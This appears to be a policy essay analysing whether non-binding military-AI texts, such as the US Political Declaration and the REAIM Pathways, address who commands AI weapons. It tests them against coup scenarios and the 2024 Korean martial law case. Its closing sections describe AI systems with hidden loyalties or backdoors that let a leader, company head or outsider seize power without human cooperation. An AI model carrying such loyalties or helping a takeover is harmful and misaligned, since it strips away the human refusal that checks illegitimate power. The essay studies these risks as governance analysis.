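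This could change if many governments protested that a drone without a means of deactivation was unlawful, and states that built such drones modified them in response. The Declaration might later look like the beginning of a customary rule. The protests would have to appeal to law, because a complaint that a state broke its political promise wouldn't count towards such a rule.

### A guide to existing duties

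The third, more modest and more realistic possibility is that a non-binding text can help lawyers interpret obligations that states already have. Fife reports that some members of the drafting committee pointed out that an agreement doesn't have to be binding to count as "subsequent practice" in interpreting a treaty. Subsequent practice means what the parties did after they concluded the treaty.

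Paragraph J plausibly connects to Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military objective. An operator who realizes that a drone is heading for a civilian airport can obey the duty to cancel only if there is some way to stop the drone. A lawyer could cite paragraph J as evidence that endorsing states regard disengaging or deactivating a system as a reasonable precaution, and ask why a particular army didn't take that precaution.

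This wouldn't turn paragraph J into a requirement. The army could reply that a recall system wasn't feasible for this weapon, or that it had taken other precautions, and paragraph J would support the second reply as much as it supports the complaint. The Declaration also can't settle what the Protocol means, because most of the Protocol's more than 170 parties haven't endorsed the Declaration, and the United States, which wrote the Declaration's first draft, isn't a party to the Protocol. But an endorsing state would find it awkward to argue that nobody could have been expected to consider the problem.

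Paragraph C has a much weaker connection. Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful, and Article 87 covers commanders' duties to prevent violations by their forces. Neither article requires a senior official to supervise development. A mid-ranking legal adviser can carry out a proper weapons review, and a minister can oversee a program without asking whether the weapon is lawful. Paragraph C might support the view that careful states involve senior people in dangerous programs, but it doesn't clarify any particular duty.

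Steene and Jenks partly support this use of the text. They connect paragraphs B, E and G with the law of armed conflict, for example by treating obedience to that law as part of "appropriate care", but they make no such connection for paragraph C. Paragraph J covers all military AI, so for many systems the law of armed conflict would contain no duty that the paragraph could help interpret.

### What the texts leave out

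None of the four texts has a procedure for checking whether states keep their promises. The Declaration comes closest in paragraph F, on auditing how developers built a system, but Steene and Jenks explain that this paragraph is meant to give access to a state's own defense personnel, not to outsiders. An ally that doubted whether a drone had any safeguards would have to rely on what the drone's owner chose to disclose.

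Paragraph 23 of the REAIM Pathways suggests sharing information on "governance structures and oversight arrangements". This could include which official oversees a program, so it may be more useful for learning who has authority than the Declaration's "appropriate information". But the measures are voluntary, and states share the information only "where consistent with national security". The paragraph also suggests exploring visits to facilities, with a similar condition. These visits might build trust, but they aren't inspections.

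There's no complaints procedure either. A state that thinks another has ignored paragraph C can raise it privately, criticize the other state publicly or bring it up when the endorsing states meet. Nobody has to answer, and no committee decides who is right. The commission of experts attached to the REAIM process recommended a permanent mechanism for dialogue, which might have given states a regular place to raise such disputes. The Pathways left it out, and RSIS attributes this to states' wariness about the cost of new multilateral platforms.

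Endorsing states don't have to pass any laws. Under paragraph A of the Declaration, they should ensure that their armed forces adopt the principles, and a ministry can do this with an internal order. In the Blueprint, the endorsers stress the importance of several things, including "legislation as appropriate", and the Call to Action invites states to write national frameworks. A law would make a difference because a parliament could use it to name the official who approves a system, and a court might be able to enforce it. Fife notes that a non-binding international agreement can have binding effects under a participant's domestic law, but each state decides whether to give it such effects.

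The texts have no procedure for withdrawal. A state can leave the Declaration by writing a letter, making an announcement or quietly stopping taking part, whereas a state leaving Additional Protocol I has to give notice and normally remains bound for another year. If an endorsement were a binding unilateral declaration, the state couldn't revoke it arbitrarily. The 2006 principles would require it to consider, among other things, how far other states had relied on its promise and whether circumstances had fundamentally changed.

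### When a government changes

A treaty binds the state, so a new government inherits it. The Declaration is also an undertaking by states, and an endorsement doesn't automatically end with an election, but a new government has no legal duty to honor it. It can renounce the endorsement, stay on the list of endorsers but do nothing, or decide that much less oversight is now "appropriate". Other states might not notice this last change, since the wording of the commitment would stay the same.

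Governments can easily stop endorsing REAIM documents. The United States did so after a change of president, and China did so without a change of leader. Declining a new text doesn't cancel an old endorsement, so both countries remain on record as supporting the Call to Action. But their later decisions make it harder for other states to count on their interest in the process.

Domestic rules offer more continuity than an endorsement. If a government's directive requires senior approval, a successor that wants to drop the requirement has to change the directive openly or instruct officials to ignore it. A directive is only a modest obstacle, and easier to undo than a statute, because an administration can usually rewrite its own directives, as the order to update Directive 3000.09 shows.

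### A treaty or voluntary practices

Campaigners who want a treaty on autonomous weapons saw the Declaration as a setback. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* quotes an official of Stop Killer Robots who called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and saw it as an attempt to undermine the global effort toward a treaty. On this view, a voluntary text lets governments look responsible while avoiding rules that could stop them from building a weapon. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reported that human rights experts and academics also criticized the Call to Action because it was non-binding and did not address dangers such as AI-guided drones.

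Like the campaigners, a clear majority of states in the Geneva talks favored a binding instrument, according to the *American Journal of International Law* note. In February 2023, a week after the Hague summit, 33 Latin American and Caribbean countries called for urgent negotiations. That July, the UN Secretary-General called on states to conclude such an instrument by 2026.

In March 2023, the State Department sent Breaking Defense a written reply to questions about that call. It argued that starting treaty negotiations would be irresponsible and likely to fail because states in the Geneva group still had "basic disagreements" about which weapons they were discussing and what problem they were trying to solve. The United States and several allies had instead proposed principles and good practices, based on existing IHL, that states could implement immediately. The department added that treaty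 supporters should back this proposal too, as an intermediate step, because a treaty would need the same groundwork.

This reply was about autonomous weapons, not military AI in general. The practices that could start immediately were those in the allied proposal, which the Geneva group had not adopted. The department described the Declaration as "complementary to, but independent of" the Geneva work. The reply is not an American argument against a treaty on, for example, software that recommends targets, because nobody had asked about one.

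The reply's forecast has been fairly accurate. In November 2026 the states in Geneva still couldn't agree on a mandate to negotiate, and the Secretary-General's deadline is about to pass without a treaty. But the United States helped bring this about, since it was among the countries that resisted a binding result. The claim that a treaty needs agreement first is also only partly right. States often settle definitions during negotiations, and they have sometimes left a forum that works by consensus to negotiate with whoever is willing, as they did for the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The largest military powers may stay out of a treaty made this way.

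Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024), by the former White House official Brianna Rosen, makes a different case for voluntary norms. Rosen argues that experience with drone warfare suggests that policy guidance, rules of engagement and codes of conduct may restrain armed forces more effectively in practice than regulation. The argument has some merit, because soldiers follow their orders and training more closely than they follow a treaty. But rules of engagement aren't voluntary for the soldiers who receive them, and a commander can punish someone who breaks them. The comparison therefore supports turning the Declaration into orders, but it doesn't show that the Declaration restrains armed forces without them.

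If states copied paragraphs C and J word for word into a treaty, they would be legally bound to oversee certain systems "appropriately" and to adopt "appropriate" safeguards, but a government could meet both duties with very little effort. A voluntary text could be much more demanding if it named the official who must approve a weapon and stated when approval is due. Treaty supporters therefore need to argue for precise wording as well as legal force.

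According to RSIS, the REAIM commission of experts recommended a legally binding agreement requiring humans to keep control over decisions to authorize the use of nuclear weapons. The governments that endorsed the Pathways five months later took note of the commission's report but left that recommendation out.

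## What endorsing states have done since

States that endorsed the Declaration promised to implement its ten measures, and in March 2024 many of them met to discuss how. They formed three working groups, including one on oversight by senior officials. The United States has since suspended its work on the Declaration. Some endorsing states have rules on who oversees military AI, but there's little public evidence that any adopted such a rule because of the Declaration.

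### The Maryland meeting

More than 150 representatives of 60 countries met for two days in Maryland, according to Breaking Defense. Forty-six of the countries, including the United States, had endorsed the Declaration, and the other 14 came as observers. Eight of the 54 states that had endorsed it by then did not attend.

Madeline Mortelmans, then acting assistant secretary of defense for strategy, said that the Declaration was "not just a piece of paper" and that the United States wasn't imposing its own standards on countries with different institutions. But the agenda drew heavily on Pentagon practice, including its 2020 ethical principles and online Responsible AI Toolkit. Matthew Kuan Johnson, the toolkit's chief architect, said the task was to turn high-level principles into processes, tests and metrics that would show whether a state was following them.

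The three groups divided nine of the ten measures between them:

| Working group | Leads in March 2024 | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | Defined uses, testing, safeguards including deactivation (paragraphs H to J) |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | Appropriate care, auditable methods, training (paragraphs E to G) |
| Oversight | Austria | Legal reviews, senior officials, unintended bias (paragraphs B to D) |

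Paragraph A, on getting armed forces to adopt the principles, was left out.

Mortelmans said the United States chose the technical subjects because it had a comparative advantage in them. The United States had as much to offer the oversight group, since its senior review was probably the most detailed example of paragraph C in practice. Austria wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which the United States opposes. A chair with that view might have pushed for a demanding reading of paragraph C, but the group had no power to impose one.

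### What the groups produced

The groups had about a year to work before the endorsing states were due to meet again in 2025, at a place they hadn't yet chosen. It isn't clear whether that meeting took place.

The best evidence of what the oversight group did comes from two of its members, Austria and Germany. In April 2025 they sent their views on military AI to the UN Secretary-General, who published them in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025). By then Germany had joined Austria as co-chair. Austria wrote that they had been "facilitating the sharing of best practices" in dealing with challenges and formulating policies. Neither country's reply mentions an agreed definition of "high-consequence applications", a model procedure for senior officials or any published guidance. The announcement of a UN side event on the Declaration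 similarly lists expert exchanges, best practices and capacity-building.

Through exchanges like these, a small defense ministry that has never reviewed an AI system could learn from the Pentagon which test results to ask for, and when. Mallory Stewart, then an assistant secretary of state, told Breaking Defense that the process had the advantage of letting governments discuss their difficulties with one another behind closed doors. Officials are probably more candid in private, but outsiders can't see what ministries learn and so have very little evidence that the Declaration has changed anything.

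Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (July 2026) reported that the United States "has suspended its efforts" on the Declaration, despite considerable support among like-minded states. The article gives no date or reason for the suspension. The United States had launched the text, hosted the first meeting and co-led a working group, so much of the joint work probably stopped when it suspended its efforts. The other leads could continue on their own. In its 2025 reply, Germany promised to keep implementing political commitments such as the Declaration and to seek wider support for them, but this was a statement of intent made more than a year before the article appeared.

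### Named officials, thresholds and the power to refuse

A national policy would give paragraph C real content if it named the responsible official, specified which systems the official must examine and allowed the official to reject them. The American senior review process does all three for certain autonomous weapons. Other endorsing states have published policies that meet some of these conditions.

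In November 2024, the British Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, which requires defence organisations to appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers. This gives each organisation an identifiable person whom a minister or parliamentary committee could question, which the Declaration does not provide for. But the appointment shows only that someone senior is overseeing AI. It amounts to authorization only if that person can stop a project from going ahead.

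Japan's defense ministry took a different approach in its June 2025 guidelines on AI in the research and development of defense equipment. The guidelines sort projects by risk, put the high-risk ones through legal, policy and technical review, and rule out developing fully autonomous lethal weapons. They therefore contain a threshold and a way to stop a project, the two most obvious omissions from paragraph C. However, they apply only to research and development, while paragraph C also covers deployment. A system that passed review during development could still be deployed without a senior official reviewing it again.

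In its reply to the Secretary-General, France says it wants developers to classify systems during design by how critical their functions are, and to repeat the checks at intervals that depend on what is at stake. It also calls for a new legal review when added components may significantly change a weapon's effects. That would help with software updates, which paragraph C doesn't mention. France says human responsibility requires "chains of responsibility" that formally cover the people in charge of command, control and execution. An operator or military leader must also be able to judge whether a system's results comply with orders and the law. The reply doesn't specify who approves a system or at what rank.

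Germany emphasizes a "framework of human control", a set of steps and actions that set the boundaries within which an algorithm may operate. This is closer to paragraph J than to paragraph C, because it limits what the machine can do and doesn't assign a decision to a senior person.

#### What 31 states told the Secretary-General

The Secretary-General's report reproduces replies from 31 states, not including the United States. Of the first nine alphabetically, Argentina to Germany, none mentions oversight by senior officials, and only Austria and Germany mention the Declaration by name. The Secretary-General's summary of all 31 replies doesn't mention senior officials, so if any of the other states raised the subject, it wasn't a major theme.

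The General Assembly had asked about the opportunities and challenges of military AI. States didn't have to describe their internal procedures, so a government with a strict approval system could have left it out of its answer. But Austria and Germany were leading the group responsible for paragraph C, and they had more reason than other states to present senior oversight as an achievement.

The summary covers command and deactivation only slightly better. It records that states stressed human responsibility, including within "a responsible chain of human command and control", the phrase diplomats agreed on in Geneva in 2019. It mentions securely disabling systems only "at the point of retirement", not during a mission. It lists clear operational boundaries as a way to prevent unintended behavior.

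Egypt's reply makes one of the more useful suggestions about thresholds. It proposes that states in UN talks put command and control and target selection ahead of logistics, intelligence and surveillance, and offensive capabilities ahead of defensive ones. A ministry could use the same list to decide which systems count as high-consequence. Senior officials would then handle programs that select targets but not those that order spare parts. One weakness is that the list ranks surveillance below target selection. Surveillance software may supply the coordinates for a strike, so its mistakes can be as deadly as the targeting program's.

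Many governments may not have worked out a policy yet. Palayer, Bruun and Vincent Boulanin note in SIPRI's 2026 yearbook that 73 states replied to a similar request about autonomous weapons in 2024. They suggest that states have more capacity to deal with autonomous weapons, or at least more developed positions on them. When the Netherlands introduced a resolution on military AI in 2025, its delegate acknowledged that some states were "still developing their national approaches", according to a United Nations transcript.

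### New practices and old ones

A state that follows paragraph C today may have done so before the Declaration existed. The clearest example is the United States, whose senior review dates from 2012 and so can't be an effect of the Declaration.

Germany's reply points to another source. It first lists the principles that NATO adopted in 2021, which Germany helped to write, and says that the German armed forces follow them. It then turns to the Declaration in a paragraph that starts "In addition". Britain had also published ethical principles for military AI in 2022, so JSP 936 had a domestic origin, and the ministry could have developed it without prompting from Washington.

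Japan's guidelines are a better candidate because they came out after Japan endorsed the Declaration. But the timing is weak evidence that the Declaration influenced them, since Japan was also taking part in the Geneva talks and the REAIM summits and had its own reasons to settle how its researchers should handle AI.

The same difficulty affects nearly every endorsing state in Europe. Germany has endorsed the Declaration, the Call to Action, the Blueprint, the Paris Declaration on human control of AI-enabled weapons, and the NATO principles. If its defense ministry appointed a new senior official, any of the five might be the reason, or none. An order that cites paragraph C and gives an official a duty that nobody had before would be convincing evidence. A minister's statement that the Declaration had prompted the change would also help, though ministers have an incentive to present existing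 practice as fulfilling a promise.

The working groups are the only development that clearly resulted from the Declaration. The Declaration may also have had effects that are harder to see. For example, an official who wanted to keep an existing review could tell a minister that abolishing it would embarrass the country in front of its allies. If the minister agreed, the review would continue, and nobody would count that as a result of the Declaration.

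### Why support fell at A Coruña

Governments find it hard to show that they have followed a non-binding text, but they can easily endorse one. Support for the REAIM Pathways still fell in February 2026, and delegates and observers gave several reasons.

- Relations between the United States and Europe made some governments reluctant to sign anything jointly, attendees told Reuters in the report that Dawn carried. RSIS mentions the possible annexation of Greenland, the war in Ukraine and the regulation of large technology companies.
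- Governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries don't. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called this a "prisoner's dilemma".
- Some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, according to Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) who advised on the process.
- The summit took place months later than planned, and RSIS thinks some of the momentum was lost in the meantime.

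Observers have also blamed competition from the UN, where a separate discussion of military AI began in 2024. RSIS rejects this explanation because the Netherlands and South Korea, which started the REAIM process, also sponsored the UN resolutions. Their role in both shows that they didn't intend the two processes to compete, but a government with few diplomats may still have preferred to wait for the UN.

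Afina's explanation would be the most relevant to command, because the REAIM Pathways go further than their predecessors on chains of command and on sharing information about oversight. But these clauses only invite states to act, so they can't have been much of an obstacle to endorsement. Diplomatic tension explains the timing better, since several governments that did not endorse the Pathways in 2026 had endorsed the Blueprint only seventeen months earlier.

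#### China and the United States

China's official position doesn't explain its refusal, since it is at least as strong as the Pathways on the principle of human control. According to a foreign ministry summary translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, the head of the Chinese delegation, Li Chijiang, called at the summit for weapons to remain under human control at all times and for the UN to play its proper role. China's 2025 reply to the Secretary-General likewise describes human beings as "the ultimate subject of responsibility".

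Geopolitechs also relays an explanation from Jin Liang, a *Beijing Daily* reporter, that China found the principles vague, thought they could entrench Western dominance and wanted room to develop its own military AI. This is a journalist's analysis, not a government statement, but it fits China's earlier decision not to endorse the Blueprint. The complaint about vagueness seems to contradict Afina's point that the text was too concrete for some. They could both be right, because a document can make detailed recommendations on testing and training while leaving "responsible use" undefined.

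Jin says the United States refused because it wanted to protect its technological lead and avoid writing rules with China. A Chinese newspaper isn't a good source on American motives, and the Reuters report quotes no American official on them. Just Security notes that the United States hasn't rejected the REAIM process as it has rejected a role for the UN. Kenya plans to host the fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027, which would give the United States another chance to clarify its position.

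### The General Assembly resolutions

The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the first General Assembly resolution on military AI, 79/239. The Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024, with the United States voting in favor. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage of a system's life and asked the Secretary-General to collect the views that went into the 2025 report.

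The second resolution, 80/58, passed on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China voted in favor. The resolution's main decision was to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. Neither this decision nor the 2024 request for views settled anything about who should command military AI.

Two other resolutions from the same session came closer to the subject. Resolution 80/57, on autonomous weapons, stressed the role of humans in the use of force to ensure responsibility and accountability, according to Palayer and Bruun. It passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States had supported the previous year's version but voted against this one, and China abstained. On Resolution 80/23, about the risks of combining AI and nuclear weapons, RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state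 voted against or abstained, including those that have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. These votes don't cancel the promises, because a government can accept that principle and still object to the General Assembly discussing its arsenal.

The Geneva exchanges were deliberately modest. Small Wars Journal's *The UN's (In)formal Exchanges on Military AI* (2026), by an analyst in Singapore's defence ministry, describes how delegations negotiated their name. Someone proposed a series of webinars. Others wanted assurances that the meetings would have no official status and wouldn't prejudge national positions. The sponsors settled on "exchanges", which was broad enough to satisfy most delegations, and the only required result was a factual summary.

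The meetings took place from 15 to 17 June 2026 without the United States. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Participants didn't agree on any of these measures, and Russia firmly opposed binding ones. Many participants insisted that humans must make decisions on using nuclear weapons.

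According to Just Security, most states at the exchanges wanted a new UN process, and many thought the obvious form was a working group open to every state. Russia said it could accept a dialogue that worked by consensus and included all the major powers. These conditions would give Russia and the United States a veto. South Korea's ambassador proposed that states prepare follow-up steps for the General Assembly to discuss in the autumn.

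The title of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* appears to refer to a vote in October 2026. If so, support on autonomous weapons, a separate subject, has stayed almost level. The same month, UNIDIR announced a forum on military AI for governments, companies and researchers. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) notes that the institute's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do.

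### The current American position

The United States now opposes most UN work on the governance of military AI. It voted against resolution 80/58, and its delegation explained that the text "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. According to Just Security, it also argued that letting the UN determine the future of AI would violate national sovereignty. In 2026 it opposed putting emerging technologies on the agenda of the UN Disarmament Commission, which then met only informally.

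This opposition has limits. In its *Explanation of vote* from the 2025 session, the United States said it was "pleased to join consensus" on a cybersecurity resolution, although it warned against exorbitant costs. Geiss told reporters that all five major nuclear powers, including the United States, had helped fund UNIDIR's new center on AI, peace and security.

None of these objections is aimed at the Declaration. A government that dislikes UN rules on AI could still favor a voluntary text that it wrote and promoted among its partners. According to Small Wars Journal, the American delegation made a similar argument against over-regulation during the 2025 negotiations, and the Declaration regulates very little. The suspension that Just Security reports is not a withdrawal, so the United States seems to remain an endorsing state that has stopped working on its own text.

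The suspension doesn't breach paragraph C or J, because the Pentagon can oversee its high-consequence systems and build safeguards into them without holding international meetings. But the endorsing states also said that they "will" continue discussing the measures, promote them and engage other countries. Even without access to secret weapons programs, another endorsing state could reasonably complain that Washington is no longer doing so.

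## Testing the texts against disputes over who commands

A government can follow every clause of the Declaration and still have weapons under the wrong person's command. Four hypothetical cases show how much the four texts would do to prevent that. In each, the machines work properly and the danger comes from the people giving the orders.

### A fleet that obeys one leader

Suppose a defense ministry builds 10,000 armed drones that take orders from the president personally. They recognize the president's voice and a private cryptographic key, and would keep obeying both after the president lost an election. The ministry's senior officials know this, yet they review the program twice and sign their approval each time.

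Paragraph C calls only for oversight, and the officials have done more than that. The ministry could also meet most of the other measures in the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Engineers can document the drones' loyalty openly so that defense personnel can audit it under paragraph F. Paragraph D calls on states to minimize only "unintended" bias. Steene and Jenks explain that a state may knowingly build a bias into a system, such as a promotion program that favors air-defense officers. They weren't thinking of loyalty to a politician, but a deliberate preference for one person's orders is also an intended bias.

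The opening paragraph is more of an obstacle to drones that obey the president personally. A president who commands 10,000 drones directly hardly forms a "chain" of command, though the ministry could fix that by passing the orders through a general. The objection is much stronger once the president leaves office, because a private citizen then commands the state's weapons and the state can't plausibly call their use accountable. Until then, the drones behave exactly as they would if they obeyed the office. The fault is in their design, but none of the clauses on design covers whom a system should obey.

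The texts offer more protection against a loyalty that the manufacturer hides from the ministry than against one that senior officials approve. If the loyalty is hidden, the documentation is false, contrary to paragraph F, and the drones have a function outside their defined uses, contrary to paragraph H. If the drones suddenly started taking orders from the manufacturer's owner, the ministry would see unintended behavior of the kind paragraph J covers. The REAIM Pathways also mention "adversarial manipulation of data, models and outputs".

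### Autonomous forces at the legislature

A president expects parliament to vote at midnight to end a state of emergency, and orders armed ground robots to seal the building. There's no armed conflict, so international humanitarian law doesn't apply. Additional Protocol II, on civil wars, expressly excludes riots and isolated acts of violence.

The Declaration also requires compliance with other "applicable international law", which, as Steene and Jenks note, depends partly on the treaties a state has joined. The obvious candidate is human rights law, which the Declaration doesn't name but paragraph 8 of the Pathways does. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits arbitrary killing and detention, and protects citizens' right to take part in public affairs through freely chosen representatives. A government may suspend some of these rights in a proclaimed emergency,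 but not the right to life.

Other states would therefore have a strong complaint if the robots shot a legislator and a reasonable one if they only locked the doors. However, the constitution, not human rights law, determines whether the president may send the army to parliament. The four texts cover only military AI, so they may not apply if the robots belong to the police.

South Korea, which Wang lists among the Declaration's supporters, had a similar case involving human soldiers. On 3 December 2024, less than three months after the Seoul summit, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly.

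*The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes several officers who refused or stalled. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun was ordered to bring lawmakers out of the building, but he told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, whose approval was needed for helicopter flights over Seoul, refused three times because nobody would clearly explain their purpose. The legal director of the Army's 1st Corps advised that an order connected with martial law was illegal, and the corps sent no troops.

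Yoon had declared martial law at 22:27. The helicopters landed at 23:40, about 40 minutes later than they would have without Kim's refusals. At 01:02 the Assembly voted to call for an end to martial law. Won says the delay gave enough lawmakers time to arrive. That's plausible, but the soldiers still had 82 minutes at the Assembly before the vote. Their reluctance to use force, which Won also describes, must have mattered at least as much. Lawmakers also helped block the troops, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*.

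South Korean courts later judged the affair under domestic law. Newsday reported that the Constitutional Court removed the national police chief, who had carried out Yoon's orders while clearly aware that they were "unconstitutional, unlawful". By Won's account, the court removed him even though he hadn't cooperated with the order to arrest lawmakers. *South Korean court hands life sentence to ex-president Yoon* (Connor, 2026) reports that a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection in February 2026, more than fourteen months after the event. The court could try him only because the attempt had failed.

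If robots had replaced the soldiers and software had cleared the flights, the Assembly would have had to rely on someone having programmed them to refuse. None of the four texts contains a recommendation that states program such refusals.

### An officer who switches off a working system

On the night of the vote, a captain at the robots' control station decides that the president's order is unlawful and shuts the robots down. The robots were doing what their designers and the president intended, so paragraph J, which concerns unintended behavior, neither covers the shutdown nor forbids it. The captain could cite paragraph G, under which trained users make "context-informed judgments", but that clause is about understanding a system's capabilities and limits, and it would be hard to read a right to disobey into it.

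The captain would have a stronger legal case for refusing an order to bomb a hospital in wartime. The appropriate care in paragraph E would then include obeying the law of armed conflict, and under customary law soldiers must refuse a manifestly unlawful order. Outside armed conflict, the captain depends mostly on national military law and may face a court-martial for refusing.

Paragraph 10 of the Pathways also covers omissions, so it could count against the captain whether the captain let the robots seal parliament or left parliament unguarded. The audit trails and incident reports in paragraph 18 would help a court establish what the captain knew, but they don't give it a standard for judging the decision.

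The captain may also be wrong, because a single camera feed might not show that gunmen are on their way to parliament and the robots are there to stop them. If any officer could disable any system based on a personal view of the law, a single traitor could disarm an air-defense network. The Korean officers mostly took less drastic steps. Colonel Kim withheld a permission that was his to give, and the lawyers gave the advice their jobs required.

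*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons can allow human disobedience at all. If the systems are too dangerous to allow it, the paper argues, states should question whether to build them. Most governments would probably answer that they already own such weapons. But the question is useful for senior officials to ask during development, when they can still change who can intervene.

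### Two commanders

Parliament now votes to remove the president. The president says that too few members were present for the vote to count, but the vice president takes the oath of office. One of them orders the drone fleet to surround the capital, and the other orders it back to base.

Each claimant is human, heads a chain of command and promises to answer for what the fleet does. Even in wartime, IHL would provide no basis for choosing between them, because responsible command in the legal sense doesn't depend on a lawful title. Paragraph 20 of the Pathways, on clear chains of command, doesn't resolve the dispute either, because both claimants accept the rule of succession but disagree about whether the vote triggered it. The paragraph would have helped if the president had died and the army had needed to know who was next.

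In the meantime, the drones will follow whatever rule the engineers have built in, so at least for that night the engineers will in effect have decided a question that belongs to a court.

| Rule built into the fleet | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Obey the existing key until someone revokes it | The president keeps the fleet |
| Obey whoever the ministry's key office certifies | A technical official picks the commander |
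| Obey the latest order from either claimant | The fleet goes back and forth |
| Launch no attacks until a court rules | Neither side can use the fleet to attack, and a foreign enemy may take advantage |

Any of these could be part of an "explicit, well-defined" design under paragraph H. A drone out of radio contact may not learn of the dispute. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on keeping autonomous systems within the law, notes that military systems may operate without communications, faster than a commander can intervene, and alongside allies' systems. An ally flying in the same formation would have to decide for itself which of the two claimants to cooperate with.

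Rival claims to command are a realistic possibility among the endorsing states. Depp lists Libya among the countries that joined in November 2023, and for much of the past decade rival administrations in the west and east of Libya have had their own armed forces. The Declaration doesn't specify whose forces an endorsement covers in such a country.

### Do the clauses together rule out personal loyalty?

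No single clause of the Declaration prohibits the loyal fleet, but a defender of the text could argue that several clauses together do. Steene and Jenks encourage reading the clauses together by describing the Declaration's elements as mutually reinforcing and best considered as a whole.

The argument starts with accountability, which means answering to someone else. A leader whose weapons would protect them from courts, parliament and voters therefore isn't accountable in any useful sense. "Responsible" command likewise requires a commander who answers to somebody. "Whatever the leader orders" isn't a well-defined use. Auditors in the ministry would find the system's loyalty to the leader in the design documents, and their superiors could hardly call the system responsible once they knew about it.

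The argument is strongest on paragraph B, which says states should take "appropriate steps" to ensure that they use military AI consistently with international law. Soldiers sometimes refuse unlawful orders, and a state that replaces them with machines built to obey every order removes that safeguard. If the state adds no other safeguard, it's hard to see how its steps could be appropriate.

This argument is persuasive against a fleet that obeys one person forever and without limits, but much weaker against one that obeys the president only during the president's term and refuses to commit war crimes. Such a fleet could still surround parliament. Paragraph B refers to international law, whereas a bloodless coup is mainly a crime under domestic law. The auditors in paragraph F work for the same ministry that ordered the fleet, and the paragraph doesn't require anyone to act on what they find.

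On the simpler, opposing reading, the texts presuppose that each state's commander is already known. Most of the safeguards concern accidents: unintended bias, failures, unintended consequences and unintended behavior. Most of the remaining clauses concern competent staff and lawful use, mainly in armed conflict. The Declaration doesn't mention constitutions, legislatures, elections or the transfer of power. Its phrase on the chain of command came from the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, not from a debate about coups.

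The second reading fits the wording better, because such careful drafters would probably have mentioned personal armies if they had meant to prohibit them.

### Why states leave command to domestic law

Constitutions allocate command in different ways. The American president is always commander in chief. In Germany the defense minister commands the armed forces in peacetime, and the chancellor takes over when the country enters a state of defense. In some monarchies the king holds supreme command for life. A text that described the proper commander in any detail would have excluded some of the governments the United States wanted as supporters.

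Governments also don't want foreigners to judge their legitimacy. If the Declaration required "lawful" command, a neighboring state that disliked an election result could accuse the winner of violating the Declaration. States that disagree about which government to recognize would repeat that dispute at every meeting about military AI.

Leaders also have a self-interested reason to avoid a clause on coups. It would mainly restrict the executive, and the officials who negotiate these texts work for the executive.

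Sovereignty hasn't prevented states with different constitutions from agreeing that some ways of taking power are unacceptable. African states agreed in the African Union's founding treaty to reject unconstitutional changes of government, and the Union suspends members whose governments take power that way. The Organization of American States has a Democratic Charter with a similar purpose. These commitments are regional, and governments apply them unevenly.

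### Research on AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom may refuse. The paper describes three ways AI could make that cooperation less necessary. A head of state or general could replace staff with AI systems openly loyal to that leader. The head of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that an army later buys. Or a few officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for planning, cyberattacks and weapons development.

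Other researchers explain why refusal matters. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) identifies two ways in which security forces restrain a government. They can refuse particular orders, and the government has to avoid antagonizing them because they could overthrow it or let others do so. Automation weakens both restraints. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that outsiders might capture an automated army through backdoors, cyberattacks or instructions that insiders have planted. In a Lawfare podcast, the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe uses the term "AI henchmen" for perfectly loyal agents willing to break the law for the person they serve.

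This work is mostly reasoning about systems that no army is known to have, and much of it comes from one research organization, Forethought. The Korean case supports its claim that subordinates can obstruct a coup, but doesn't show how easily machines would replace them. Even a robot army needs people to arm, repair and refuel it, and they could refuse. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, suggests this might not be enough, because AI could help an autocrat watch the remaining staff for foot-dragging as well as replace some of them. Gunitsky still doubts that rulers will escape betrayal this way, and retells a Stanisław Lem fable in which a king merges with his whole capital so that nobody is left to betray him, and then his own dreams plot against him.

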